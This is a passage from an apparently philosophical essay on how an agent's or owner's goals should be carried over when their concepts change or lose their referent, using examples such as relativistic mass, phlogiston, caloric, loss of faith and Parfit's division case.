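**Giving every candidate full value** means, for a limit, that neither mass may exceed 1 kg. Relativistic mass is never smaller than rest mass, so only the relativistic limit matters, and the agent must remove the moving body. For a goal to *collect* at least 1 kg, either mass will do, so the agent can take a 0.9 kg body and speed it up until its relativistic mass reaches 1 kg. The owner also can't add the candidates together, because the 0.9 kg body at rest would count as 1.8 kg and the agent would remove it, although the old goal plainly allowed it. Adding works for carbon because no atom is both carbon-12 and carbon-14, but the two masses are measurements of the same body.

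If the agent averages rest mass and relativistic mass with equal weights, the moving body has a mixed mass of 1.0125 kg and breaks the limit. If rest mass gets a weight of 0.56 or more, the body is within the limit. Newton's physics doesn't determine the weight, and neither does partial denotation, which doesn't come in degrees. The agent could instead average the verdicts, with 1 for a kept limit and 0 for a broken one, so that the moving body scores 0.5. De Blanc's translation map φ would do this if it mapped the moving body half to an old state with 0.9 kg in the chamber and half to one with 1.125 kg. Averaging verdicts avoids inventing a third kind of mass, but it has the strange result that the agent would rather take a 60% chance of a chamber clearly within the limit and a 40% chance of one clearly over it than leave the moving body alone.

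Papineau (1996) argues that theoretical terms have imprecise definitions, which usually does no harm because every version of the definition picks out the same thing. When the versions pick out different things, he thinks we have to refine the definition. An owner can refine *mass* by looking at how the old agent used it. If the agent read the mass off a scale under a sealed chamber, the role favours relativistic mass, because a body bouncing around inside at 0.6 of light speed would add about 1.125 kg to the average reading. If it counted the blocks of metal put into the chamber, the role favours rest mass. An agent that did both has the problem Field found in Newton's use of *mass*, and someone has to decide which part of the role matters more.

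**Acting only where all candidates agree.** Field's truth rule can be turned into a rule for choosing, under which the agent prefers one outcome to another only if it is at least as good on every candidate and better on at least one. The rule needs no weights, and the agent never makes a choice that is worse on both masses. But the agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

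Suppose the goal is instead to "keep the mass as low as possible", and there are three chambers. X holds the 0.9 kg body at 0.6 of light speed, Y holds a 1 kg body at rest, and Z holds a 1.01 kg body at rest. The agent prefers Y to Z because Y is better on both rest mass and relativistic mass. It has no preference between X and Y because X is better on rest mass but worse on relativistic mass, and it has no preference between X and Z for the same reason. If it were indifferent between X and Y, it would have to prefer X to Z, so its lack of preference between X and Y is not indifference.

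What the agent does in such cases depends on its rule for switching chambers. If it switches only when the new chamber is better on both masses, it keeps whichever chamber it started with, so the person who set up that chamber has in effect made the choice. If it may make any switch that isn't worse on both, it can go from Y to X and then from X to Z, even though Z is worse than Y on both masses. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse on both than an option it has already given up, but then it has to remember its past choices. Each additional candidate for the referent also makes it rarer for all the candidates to agree on which chamber is better.

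One option is to ask whoever set the goal, since she may have had a reason that settles which mass to use. If she was worried about the load on the floor, relativistic mass is the better guide. If she wanted to limit how much metal the chamber uses up, rest mass is. She may also see that limiting either mass won't protect her, since the moving body carries as much kinetic energy as nearly five megatons of TNT. But she may be unreachable, or have no reason that bears on the question.

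Her answer may not settle the question for good, either. Suppose she chooses rest mass, and the agent then puts two 0.45 kg bodies in the chamber, moving in opposite directions at 0.6 of light speed. Their rest masses add up to 0.9 kg. But in relativity the rest mass of a system includes the kinetic energy of its parts, so the pair has a rest mass of 1.125 kg. The agent then has to ask her which of the two totals she means.

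For a limit like this one, the agent should obey both versions until she answers, because it gives up only the use of some fast-moving bodies. For a target, it should count only what meets both versions. The agent loses more by being cautious when the old goal required something that no option provides under every candidate referent.

### A question the old goal never faced

Newton's physics had not already answered the question. In the old model, a 0.9 kg body has a mass of 0.9 kg at any speed, so the old goal permitted it. But that body also has a momentum of 0.9 kg times its velocity and adds 0.9 kg to the scale, so the old goal permitted a body that was 0.9 kg in every respect. No state of the old model contained a body that was 0.9 kg in one respect and 1.125 kg in another, so the goal never ranked one.

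Learning more physics won't settle the question, because the agent already knows everything relevant about the body in the chamber. The machine that wants diamond is in the same position once it knows the bonds, weight and decay rate of carbon-14. Choosing which candidate counts is a decision about what to value, even when it looks like a technical step in updating the model. For example, a programmer who writes "count the nuclei with six protons" has decided that carbon-14 counts.

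This is also why weighting candidates differs from being unsure which one is right. Suppose the owner did mean one of the two masses and wrote down which in a note now locked in a drawer, and the agent thinks each is equally likely. Leaving the moving body in the chamber is worth 1 if she meant rest mass and 0 if she meant relativistic mass. Removing it is worth 0.6 either way, because that interrupts an experiment. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent removes it. If the agent could read the note first, it would leave the body in if she wrote "rest mass" and remove it otherwise, for an expected value of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. Reading the note is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

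Now suppose there is no note and she never meant either mass in particular, but the agent gives each a weight of one half. It compares the same 0.5 with the same 0.6 and removes the body. Here the 0.5 is how much the outcome is worth to the agent. Searching for the true meaning of the goal would waste resources, because there is nothing to look up.

Field's later paper shows how beliefs differ in the two cases. He suggests that our degree of belief in a sentence should be the probability that it is *determinately* true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Earman and Fine are right about "mass" and a 70% chance that Field is. She then believes to degree 0.3 that the moving body keeps the limit, and to degree 0 that it breaks it, because it doesn't determinately break the limit on either theory. These add up to only 0.3, though she is certain that the body either keeps the limit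 or doesn't. With ordinary uncertainty they would add up to 1. The missing 0.7 is the probability she gives to the question having no determinate answer.

Timothy Williamson rejects this picture. He holds that there is always a fact about whether a vague word like "rich" applies, but that in borderline cases nobody can know it. Field assumes that Williamson would treat old scientific terms in the same way, and finds the position "beyond belief". Field accepts that there may be facts about the inside of a black hole that nobody can ever check, but thinks that whether a moderately well-off man counts as rich is a different sort of question. The disagreement matters little in practice to an agent, because a fact that nobody can know isn't worth searching for either. It matters more to the owner, who could choose the wrong mass if Williamson is right. If Field is right, she can still choose badly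 for her own purposes, but she can't get the meaning of the old goal wrong.

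## When the referent turns out not to exist

Unlike Newton's "mass", which had two quantities it could refer to, "phlogiston" had nothing to refer to. Eighteenth-century chemists used the word for a substance that they thought burning wood, rusting metal and breathing animals released into the air. They explained why a candle under a glass soon goes out by supposing that the air had taken up all the phlogiston it could hold. Most of them eventually adopted Antoine Lavoisier's theory, in which burning things take up oxygen. Philosophers still disagree about how much the older chemists got right, and the disagreement matters for repairing a goal whose object turns out not to exist.

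### Priestley's air

In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas he rated five or six times better than ordinary air for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more. The gas was oxygen, and Hao thinks Priestley referred to oxygen when he pointed to the jar, since chemists can still isolate it by his method.

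Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, explain that Philip Kitcher assigns a referent to each use of a word according to the speaker's main intention on that occasion. A speaker may intend to refer to whatever fits a description, to something present, or to whatever earlier speakers meant. By "dephlogisticated air", Priestley sometimes meant "what is left when you remove from the air the substance that burning things emit". Burning things emit no such substance, so on those occasions he referred to nothing. At other times he meant the gas that he and his mice had been breathing, so he referred to oxygen and could state truths about it.

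McLeish, a philosopher of science, argues that nothing separates these two kinds of use in the way Kitcher needs. There are three ways to try:

- We could sort the uses by what we know about oxygen. But then Priestley's success would depend on what is in our minds and not on what was in his.
- We could rely on the physical facts about the jar. But the qua problem returns, because the jar held oxygen, an element, a gas and something good to breathe, and the facts don't determine which of these he was naming.
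- We could ask what Priestley would have said if someone had taught him modern chemistry. McLeish doubts that this question always has an answer, and sees no reason why the answer would settle what he referred to at the time.

The third objection is weaker against goals than against words. Suppose Priestley had owned a machine with the goal of filling a tank with dephlogisticated air. If, after learning modern chemistry, he would have wanted the machine to continue with oxygen, that is a good reason for it to do so, whatever his word referred to in 1774. A goal also differs from an utterance because its owner sets it once and the machine acts on it for years, so there may be no single intention that determines whether the goal refers to oxygen or to nothing.

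Bishop and Stich object instead that Kitcher needs a principle connecting reference with truth to get from "Priestley's word referred to oxygen" to "Priestley's statement was true". Everyone accepts such a principle, but philosophers have proposed several theories of reference that assign different referents, and at most one of them can satisfy it. Kitcher never argues that his does. The owner of the tank would make the same mistake if she picked a theory of reference, worked out that "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen, and concluded that oxygen should be her machine's goal. With another theory, she would have concluded that nothing could go into the tank. She needs a reason to think that the theory she picked identifies what would satisfy the goal.

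### What survived of the phlogiston theory

Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that the phlogiston theory described some of the world's causal structure correctly, and that some of its central terms can count as referring. But he doesn't think a defence of scientific realism should depend on whether they refer. He favours ontic structural realism, which takes the structure of the world, rather than the objects in it, as basic.

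The history gives some support to the idea that structure survived. Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* quotes Henry Cavendish, who wrote in 1784 that adding dephlogisticated air to a body comes to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water, and concluded that it would be very hard to decide between the theories by experiment. Carl Scheele, who discovered chlorine, called it "dephlogisticated muriatic acid" because he thought he had removed the phlogiston from hydrochloric acid, when in modern terms he had removed the hydrogen.

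Suppose the owner of an iron gate wants to stop it from losing its phlogiston. Once she learns that phlogiston doesn't exist, she can aim to keep oxygen away from the iron, and a coat of paint serves this goal as well as it served the old one. If she had wanted to own a jar of phlogiston, no substance in the new chemistry would match what she wanted. Cavendish once believed that hydrogen was pure phlogiston, so the owner might settle for hydrogen, but iron rusting in air doesn't give off hydrogen. Goals that mention phlogiston only to describe a change like rusting carry over easily because the change is real, but goals to have the substance itself do not.

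### The rescue principle

Nearly everyone wants to be happy, but some people come to doubt that happiness exists once they think of it as neurons firing. Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, agents should by default replace X with Y in their utility functions, though other considerations can override this.

Yudkowsky's main example is heat. He imagines people who value warmth in the outside world for its own sake, and don't just want to feel warm. Then physicists discover that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Nobody gets a pleasant sense of warmth from picturing tiny balls that bump into each other, so some people are horrified and decide that heat doesn't exist and that a hot bath only fools the nerves. Others decide that heat was always made of moving particles and that the bath really is hot. Since their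 feelings don't respond to the new picture automatically, they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine particles in disordered motion. They still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter.

Yudkowsky thinks the people who are horrified have confused the fact that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe with the value judgement that only basic ingredients can be worth caring about. Physics supports only the first. He adds that the second would be a strange demand, because human feelings attach to a built-in picture of the world, and nobody had reason to expect physics to match that picture at the lowest level. People also once pictured the Sun as going around the Earth, and they didn't conclude that there was no Sun when astronomers corrected them.

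Even so, he accepts that an agent could discard the value without contradicting itself. Someone who has just heard about the particles is confused and wants to resolve the confusion, which she could do in two ways. She could erase all her feelings about warmth, and then she would neither value it nor wish that she did. Or she could attach those feelings to disordered motion, and then she would value it and want to go on doing so. Neither kind of agent has an internal conflict that would push it towards becoming the other. The first would respond to an argument for valuing warmth as it would to an argument for valuing paperclips, and the second would be equally unmoved by the suggestion that it should delete whatever turned out to have parts. So a confused person can't work out which of them to become just by trying to be consistent.

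Yudkowsky instead appeals to intuitions that the confused person still has. He thinks it doesn't seem sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Someone who gives up on warmth can still care about her friends, but if her reason was that heat consists of particles, the same reason applies to her friends, who also consist of particles. His argument is therefore strong against anyone who discards values on those grounds, but much weaker against someone who discards a value because its object never existed.

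One reader of an essay by Dai on ontological crises made a similar distinction, and thought the problem is far harder when a thing isn't real than when it just isn't fundamental. Heat, for example, is real but not fundamental, while caloric isn't real at all.

### Valuing caloric

Lavoisier got rid of phlogiston, but his own theory also contained an unobservable substance, caloric. As Chang describes it, caloric was the material fluid of heat, and Lavoisier gave it the first chapter of his 1789 textbook. He thought oxygen gas was "oxygen base" combined with a great deal of caloric, and that when something burned, the base joined the fuel and the caloric escaped as heat.

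Suppose a man who likes warmth learns this theory and decides that caloric is what makes warmth good. Later he learns that no such fluid exists. The default rule doesn't apply, because caloric doesn't consist of anything. Yudkowsky describes three things the man could do.

**He could value the nearest thing to caloric.** Yudkowsky tentatively suggests electricity. Electric charge resembles caloric in that it flows from one body to another and its total is conserved. But if the man thinks the important thing about caloric was that it melted ice and turned water into steam, the nearest thing is disordered motion. Lewis allowed a thing to fill a role "or near enough", but here two things come near in different respects. Putnam similarly proposed assuming that scientists would accept reasonable reformulations of their mistaken descriptions. He thought this meant that Niels Bohr's early use of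 "electron" still referred to electrons, but that reformulating phlogiston as oxygen would be unreasonable. Hao points out that Putnam never gave a satisfactory way to tell which reformulations are reasonable.

**He could drop the value.** He would then have no preference between a warm world and a cold one, although his body would presumably still react to cold by shivering.

**He could go back to the concept he had before the false theory.** He liked warmth long before he heard of caloric. He can treat the moral theory he built on caloric as a mistake, return to his original liking for warmth, and apply the default rule to that, which leads him to disordered motion. Yudkowsky calls this "rewind and rescue".

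Going back to what he liked in the first place can change what someone does, even if he already thinks that disordered motion is the nearest thing to caloric. According to Lavoisier's theory, a cold cylinder of oxygen holds a lot of caloric. A man who wanted to own as much caloric as possible would therefore have kept the cylinder sealed, since burning a candle in the gas would have let the caloric escape through the window. He may go on hoarding gas if he now tries to save as much of this theory as he can, but he will light the candle if he goes back to what he originally liked.

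The man can go back only because he had an earlier concept. A robot whose programmer wrote "maximise caloric" into its first utility function has none, so the only earlier concept belongs to the programmer. Nor can people go back past feelings they were born with. Yudkowsky imagines aliens whose sense of right and wrong has always been a feeling that they should obey an all-knowing Hive Queen. If they find out that she doesn't know everything, they can't return to a time before they felt this way. They might decide to obey queens who know a great deal, or try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. (He thinks they would more likely ask the Hive Queen what to do.)

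Some theories can also survive without any rewinding. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who believes in private property and is troubled to learn that her body keeps exchanging atoms with the publicly owned air. Her belief didn't come from a factual mistake about atoms, so she can keep her whole theory and accept that people can own atoms, even if the ones she owns keep changing.

### Morality without God

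A more serious case is a person who believes an act is good exactly when God wants it, and then stops believing in God. He could conclude that nothing is good and spend his life mourning the loss. He could keep the theory but replace God with the nearest thing to God, perhaps his church. Or he could give up the theory, go back to the feelings about kindness and cruelty that led him to it, and work out what to think from there.

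Yudkowsky holds that each of these is consistent, as with warmth. But he expects a confused person to prefer going back to the feelings, because the theory depended so heavily on God that keeping it without him takes a lot of stretching, while keeping the feelings takes much less.

Two problems complicate returning to an earlier concept. First, many children learn about God while they are learning right from wrong, so they may have no separate earlier concept. Second, going back can discard something good. Yudkowsky himself points out that babies don't have some of people's most treasured moral beliefs, such as the belief that every thinking being has rights. People reached these beliefs partly through factual claims he considers false, including that God created all souls equal, and Christian theology helped to cause the movement against slavery. Someone who went back past every such claim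 might also lose the belief in rights.

He also gives the opposite argument, that people are very bad at building moral theories. Most existing theories are incoherent or evil, and people often choose principles because they sound like praise for their own group. He leaves open how much to keep, and the answer seems to depend on the theory. The belief in equal rights can stand without the claim that first supported it, because people now have other reasons for it. A rule against eating a certain animal because God forbade it may have no other support.

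### Losing the ancestors

A commenter on Wentworth's essay about latent variables raised a case in which the false belief supports nearly everything. Imagine people who justify almost all their values as ways of making their ancestors happy, and who believe that the ancestors are still around to be happy or sad. If they lose this belief, they could:

1. give up everything they justified by the ancestors and pursue only the few values that never depended on them
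2. value all the same things, but no longer because of the ancestors
3. value all the same things under a more abstract idea of "making ancestors happy", without thinking that the ancestors are literally around
4. value mostly the same things, but make changes where ancestor worship had distorted their view of what was valuable

An invented example shows how these differ. A man has 12 free hours a week and splits them between rites for his ancestors, visits to relatives, and music. Suppose t hours of an activity are worth w · ln t to him, where w is the activity's weight, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The best split is then proportional to the weights. His weights are 6 for rites, 4 for relatives and 2 for music, so he spends 6, 4 and 2 hours on them. Half the weight on relatives comes from his belief that visits please the ancestors.

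| Response | Rites | Relatives | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss of belief | 6 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 1. Keep only what never depended on the ancestors | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2. Keep everything, without the old reason | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3. Keep everything, with a more abstract reason | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Keep most of it, but cut the weight of rites to 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

He spends the week the same way under the second and third responses, but his choices can differ later. Suppose he finds a letter in which his great-grandfather calls music a waste of time. The letter gives him a reason to play less if he still cares, in an abstract way, about what would have pleased his ancestors, but he can ignore it if he has dropped that concern.

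None of the responses can keep the referent, because there are no ancestors to please. Heat is the one case so far in which the referent survives:

| Response | Example | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Value what the thing consists of | Heat becomes disordered motion | The referent and most of the role |
| Value the nearest thing | Electricity for caloric, a church for God, what the ancestors would have wanted for their happiness | Part of the role |
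| Value the same things without the old reason | Rites and visits without ancestors | Only the actions that the concept prompted |
| Go back | The liking for warmth, or feelings about cruelty | An earlier concept |
| Drop the value | No preference between a warm world and a cold one | Nothing |

The commenter's fourth response is a mixture that keeps most of the actions but uses something other than ancestor worship, perhaps an earlier concept, to identify the distortions.

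### What dropping a value does to the others

If the man's belief in his ancestors had supported only the rites, dropping them would have left him with 8 hours for relatives and 4 for music, the same 2:1 ratio as before. When a utility function is a sum, deleting one term doesn't change how the remaining terms trade off. But the belief also supported half the weight on relatives, so dropping everything that depended on it gives relatives and music 6 hours each. Before someone drops a value because the belief behind it was false, he has to find out which of his other values also depended on that belief.

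The problem is worse when values multiply. Suppose he thinks a family meal is worth its pleasure times the degree to which the ancestors bless it. "Dropping the value" of the blessing could mean setting it to zero, which makes every meal worthless, so he stops having dinner with his family. It could also mean deleting the blessing from the formula, which leaves each meal worth the pleasure it gives.

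Dai doesn't think that loss of faith is much of an ontological crisis, because removing gods from a world model that also contains oneself, other people and lifeless matter changes it far less than replacing it with a model made of particles. One reader replied that even this small change can upset a person's priorities. Some believers think that displeasing God is worse than any amount of anything else. Suppose such a believer has to choose between two jobs, and thinks that one has a 30% chance of displeasing God and the other a 30.1% chance. She has to take the first, even if the second would be much better for her family. Since two options almost never carry exactly the same risk, her other values almost never affect her choices. If she stops believing in God, her choices depend entirely on those other values, and she may have no practice at weighing, say, her family against her career.

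An agent with a single goal has no other values to guide its choices if it drops that goal. If Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer removed diamond from its utility function, for example, every action would have the same utility.

### The case for dropping the value

Sometimes it is clearly right to drop the value. A magistrate who hunts witches and then stops believing in magic should not look for the nearest thing to a witch. Someone who wants to collect phlogiston and learns that it doesn't exist is in a similar position, though the stakes are lower.

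Dai goes further and thinks people dismiss nihilism too quickly. Nobody has a general method for translating human values into a model based on physics, and he suggests that there may be no acceptable one. Evolution wasn't a farsighted designer, so people may not be able to do much better than the spare-change robot that crashed. He also argues that many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a translation only if it followed from some principle. But evolution assembled human world models out of mismatched parts, and there may be no principled way to translate them. In that case, despair would be a legitimate response. He is also sceptical of Yudkowsky's claim that everything will add up to normality. Yudkowsky worries that a machine in an ontological crisis could do worse than crash, and Dai asks why anyone should be confident that people will do better.

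A reader answered that the problem has too many solutions. If the robot only has to keep collecting change in the house it came from, many translations work, and some may still work after further requirements are added. The reader is right about this, but it doesn't remove Dai's worry, because someone who hates arbitrariness is troubled precisely by having many workable translations and no reason to favour one.

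A stronger answer starts from Yudkowsky's concession that discarding a value and rebinding it are both consistent. Someone who drops all her values because no translation is principled enough has also chosen one consistent outcome over others, and the only principle she can give for that choice is her dislike of arbitrariness, which is one of her values. To justify giving up her happiness, her friends and everything else she cares about, that dislike would have to outweigh them all, and for most people it doesn't. Dai allows that despair may be premature, but suspects that some people have stronger intuitions than others that these problems have no solution. His argument still holds for a person whose aversion to arbitrariness is that strong.

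People who choose nihilism usually keep the feelings they have disowned. One of Dai's readers said he was depressed for about two weeks after he stopped believing that the universe has meaning. Then he decided that he cares about things because of the way he is built, and that this was enough. That is one person's account, but it fits Yudkowsky's observation that people can't rewrite their own code, so someone who gives up a value can still recover it. A machine that deletes a term from its utility function has nothing left that would lead it to restore the term, unless it has kept a copy of the old goal.

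## Goals about persons when the concept of a person changes

The feelings that people keep after disowning a value are probably strongest when the value concerns persons. Most human goals involve somebody, such as the person who has the goal, her children, or strangers she wouldn't harm. Dai suggests that everyday world models treat Self, Other People and Dumb Matter as basic categories, although the world doesn't divide cleanly into them. In such a model, someone's pain is like a tag on the entry for that person, and human goals refer to that tag. Selfishness is simple too, because a selfish person only has to treat the entry marked "self" differently from the rest. A model containing only particles would have no such entry, so an agent using it would have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

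Someone who wants to go on living may come to think of herself as a brain and a body with no self inside them. She would similarly have to work out which facts about the brain and body her goal was about.

### What "person" does in a goal

The concept of a person affects what people want in several ways. People care about their own future in a way they don't care about anyone else's, and they look forward to it or dread it. Derek Parfit points out in *The Unimportance of Identity* that he might care more about his child's pain than about his own, but he can't fearfully anticipate his child's pain. People also hold someone responsible only for what that same person did, which is why John Locke called "person" a forensic term, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*. A promise binds its maker, and only the person who received it can release the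 maker from it. People also owe other persons a kind of protection that they don't owe to rocks.

Philosophers have proposed at least four things that the concept could pick out:

- **A soul**, which is immaterial and indivisible, so that it either continues to exist or doesn't. Parfit thinks this view might have been true, but that there is no good evidence for it.
- **A living body.** Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, describes this view, animalism, as the claim that each of us is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. On one version, even a corpse still counts as one of us.
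- **Psychological continuity.** Two people at different times are psychologically *connected* if they share, say, a memory or an intention. They are *continuous* if overlapping chains of strong connections link them. A man who has forgotten his seventh birthday may still be continuous with the boy who enjoyed it.
- **A bundle of states.** On this view, which Parfit finds in some Buddhist texts, there are bodies, thoughts and experiences, and "person" is only a conventional name for a collection of them.

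If the bundle view is right, persons might be like witches, who never existed. Parfit agrees that there were only persecuted women, not witches, but he thinks it is a mistake to say the same of persons. He thinks persons exist in the way nations do, and a nation exists even though its existence consists in people living together on some territory. He once held that someone could fully describe reality without claiming that people exist, but he withdrew this claim in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*.

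Examining samples won't decide between these candidates, because everyone we have ever met had one body and one chain of memories that stayed together, along with a soul if people have souls. This is the qua problem again, but persons are harder to study than echidnas because we can't collect a few and examine them for whatever made each the same person from day to day.

Philosophers therefore use imaginary cases to separate the candidates. In one, a Teletransporter on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds a perfect copy. Some people think the traveller wakes up on Mars, while others think he dies and a replica wakes up. Parfit accepts that our concept of a person wasn't made for such cases, but thinks they reveal what we believe about ourselves.

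### One person and two successors

Division, which Parfit (1984) made famous in *Reasons and persons*, is the case that most clearly separates role from referent. Some people have lost the use of half their brain through a stroke or an injury and survived with little psychological change. Suppose each half of a woman's brain could support her whole mental life. If a surgeon destroyed one half and moved the other into the empty skull of a body just like hers, one person would wake up with her memories, plans and character. Parfit calls this the Single Case and thinks she would survive it, since she could survive a transplant of her whole brain and could also survive with only half of it.

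In the Double Case, the surgeon moves both halves into different bodies, and two people wake up, Lefty and Righty. Each has half of her brain and is just like her. They can't both be identical to her, because they are two people and she is one. She can't be identical to only one of them, because she has the same relation to each. It sounds odd to say that she has died, since the operation that saved her in the Single Case has succeeded twice. *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* (Hidalgo 2024) explains Parfit's view with a chess club that splits into a Tuesday club and a Wednesday club. Once we know who plays on which day, there is nothing more to find out about whether the old club survived.

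Suppose that the woman's goal before the operation is to survive, that each transplant has a 90% chance of working, and that the two outcomes are independent. Should she want both halves transplanted, or should she ask the surgeon to destroy one?

If she keeps the goal aimed at herself and accepts that a person can't be identical to two people, she survives only if exactly one transplant works. With two transplants, the chance of this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. With one half destroyed, it is 0.9. She should therefore ask the surgeon to destroy half of her brain, even though Lefty's prospects are the same either way and Righty would otherwise have had an excellent chance of a normal life. (If she is a living body, neither operation saves her, unless the brain counts as the part of an animal that carries it along.)

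If she keeps the role, her goal applies to whoever fills the role that "me tomorrow" had in her thinking. That person remembers her life, intends to finish what she started, and will have experiences that she can look forward to or dread. Lefty and Righty both fit this description. They violate only her assumption that there would be at most one such person, which she had never had a reason to doubt. The chance that at least one transplant works is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, so she should have both transplants.

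Parfit agrees with her on the second calculation. Her relation to Lefty is the same in both cases, and in the Single Case it included everything that mattered about surviving. The only difference in the Double Case is that she also has this relation to someone else. He concludes that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, not identity.

Parfit compares this with a community in which all children are twins and losing a twin does a child serious psychological harm. The parents believe that every child needs a twin. Then some couples have triplets. Strictly, none of these children has a twin, but their parents have nothing to worry about, because a child only needed a sibling.

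Parfit argues that the relation itself is the same in the two cases, rather than arguing from the role of a concept. But his conclusion amounts to a role-preserving translation that drops one clause, as Lewis allowed for a thing that fits a description "near enough". This translation leaves several matters open. The old role covered how to compare an hour of pain on Monday with two hours on Friday in one life, but not whether to spare Lefty an hour by giving Righty two, and Righty might reasonably object. The translation also doesn't settle whether two successors are worth twice as much as one, or whether a bank that lent the woman money can collect the full sum from each of them. Some philosophers conclude that "same person" conflates something psychological with something biological, and that the first matters for responsibility and compensation while the second matters for survival and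 anticipation. On that view, an agent would have to translate each of its goals about persons separately.

There are ways to avoid the choice. Parfit considered describing the result as one person with two bodies and a divided mind, and didn't find this absurd. Others deny that the woman ceases to exist when she divides. Jacob Ross argues that such denials don't save the basic intuitions of everyday ethics from the division case, and Noonan (2023) argues against him in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*. Otsuka (2016) accepts that it can be rational to anticipate the experiences of someone else who results from one's own division, but he distinguishes turning into somebody else from merely being replaced by them. If he is right, it can be rational to anticipate the experiences of someone who isn't identical to oneself, but not those of just any copy.

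### Johnston's defence of ordinary concern

In "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves", Mark Johnston replies to Parfit that people's ordinary concern for themselves and their friends never depended on a superlative self, which is something like a soul. If so, learning that there are no souls removes a picture that some people had of themselves, but what they cared about remains. On Hidalgo's account of the exchange, Johnston thinks that personal identity matters in itself, and that continuity of body or mind matters only because it makes a future person *me*.

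Johnston keeps the referent. The woman's concern is still for herself, and she learns from the new model only what she consists of. He can also keep nearly all of the role, because on his view the soul was never an important part of it. The rescue principle treats warmth the same way after physicists explain heat.

Parfit argues that personal identity can't matter, because it just consists in certain other facts, and if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter. Johnston named this the Argument from Below.

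Parfit compares two ways of treating a brain whose cells all have a defect that will eventually kill the patient. In the first, surgeons carry out a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting healthy replicas of the cells. In the second, they remove the whole brain and then insert all of the replicas. On the view that a person lasts as long as her brain, she survives the hundred operations, since a ship can survive the gradual replacement of its planks, but she doesn't survive the single one. Both procedures put the same new cells in the same places, so on this view her survival depends only on whether the surgeons alternate between removing and inserting. Parfit finds it incredible that this could matter so much, and he concludes that ceasing to exist in this way doesn't matter.

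Johnston reverses the argument. Even if the order of the surgeons' steps is trivial in itself, it can matter because it determines whether she lives or dies. He also thinks that the Argument from Below proves too much. If materialism is true, every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles. No particle matters in itself, so the argument implies that nothing matters. He concludes that the argument has a false premise, namely that only the lower-level facts can matter. For example, a painting can be valuable in itself although it consists of paint and canvas that aren't.

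Parfit concedes that the premise is false in general, and limits it to cases where the connection between the two levels is *conceptual*, so that someone who knows the lower-level facts and understands the words has nothing left to learn. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, you learn nothing more from hearing that the hill has a copse. He thinks personal identity is like the copse. If an oracle told the woman everything about the bodies and minds that will exist after her operation, and she then asked, "But will one of them be me?", the oracle could only offer her a choice of words. Facts about particles are different, because a list of particle positions and a dictionary wouldn't tell anyone what the woman is thinking. So the limited premise applies to identity but doesn't lead to nihilism. Parfit thinks anyone who still insists that identity matters is "treating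 language as more important than reality".

Johnston answers that the connection isn't conceptual. Reflecting on the word "person" can't show that there are no souls. Hidalgo notes that Parfit himself rejects souls for lack of evidence and says that strong evidence of reincarnation would have supported their existence. Hidalgo thinks this reply succeeds against Parfit, and that defending Parfit's conclusions requires a more radical Buddhist view of persons.

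Parfit's view has some support here, because the woman has already learned that there are no souls by the time she has to translate her goal, so the remaining question may well be about words. But this defence treats an empirical discovery as something she knew before the conceptual question arose. If she may treat all of chemistry and psychology the same way, facts about what people think and feel might follow from facts about particles plus those sciences, and it becomes harder to explain why the argument doesn't lead to nihilism.

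Johnston's position still seems to imply that the woman should have half of her brain destroyed. Garrett (2004), in *Johnston on Fission*, reports that Johnston presents division as a paradox, and a case in which ordinary assumptions break down is weak evidence about ordinary cases. But she still needs an answer before the surgery. According to *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, Johnston holds in his later book *Surviving Death* that selves don't exist and that a person might survive as both products of a division. He also thinks that extremely good people literally survive their deaths in the lives of others. This gives the woman the answer most people would want, but only by changing what "survive" covers.

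For almost everyone, the two positions recommend the same behaviour, because identity and psychological continuity coincide in ordinary life. They could still differ about old age, since psychological connections fade. Suppose that a woman of 40 has half as many direct connections to herself at 70 as to herself tomorrow. If her concern follows connectedness alone, an illness at 70 should worry her half as much as the same illness tomorrow. If her concern follows identity, both should worry her equally, because both are hers. Parfit's view also gives weight to continuity, which is unbroken from 40 to 70, so it would discount the later illness by less.

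Guillot and O'Brien argue in *Self Matters* that identity matters, without appealing to souls. On their view, when someone grasps that an event involves *her*, this by itself makes the event matter in a special way, and not because she is useful for some further end. This is a claim about the role of the first-person concept, although it supports Johnston's conclusion. Parfit would presumably reply that whether the event involves her is sometimes a question about words.

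### Chimpanzees and other edge cases

Concern for other people raises a different problem, which arises even without surgery. A world model that treats persons as basic classifies each thing as either a person or not. Once the model describes minds in terms of their parts, it contains things with only some of those parts. Arbital's example is the chimpanzee, which can work out means to an end and feel empathy, but has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language, in which clauses can contain other clauses. Even if nobody disputes these facts, it is still an open question whether to value chimpanzees as persons, just as the diamond machine still had to decide about carbon-14 after it had learned everything about neutrons.

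Anyone who rewrites "person" in terms of parts answers this question, whether or not she notices. Here are three invented definitions that a programmer might try:

| A person is… | Chimpanzee | Newborn baby | Irreversibly unconscious patient | Descendants of a new species with minds like ours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens* | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| something that plans and feels empathy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
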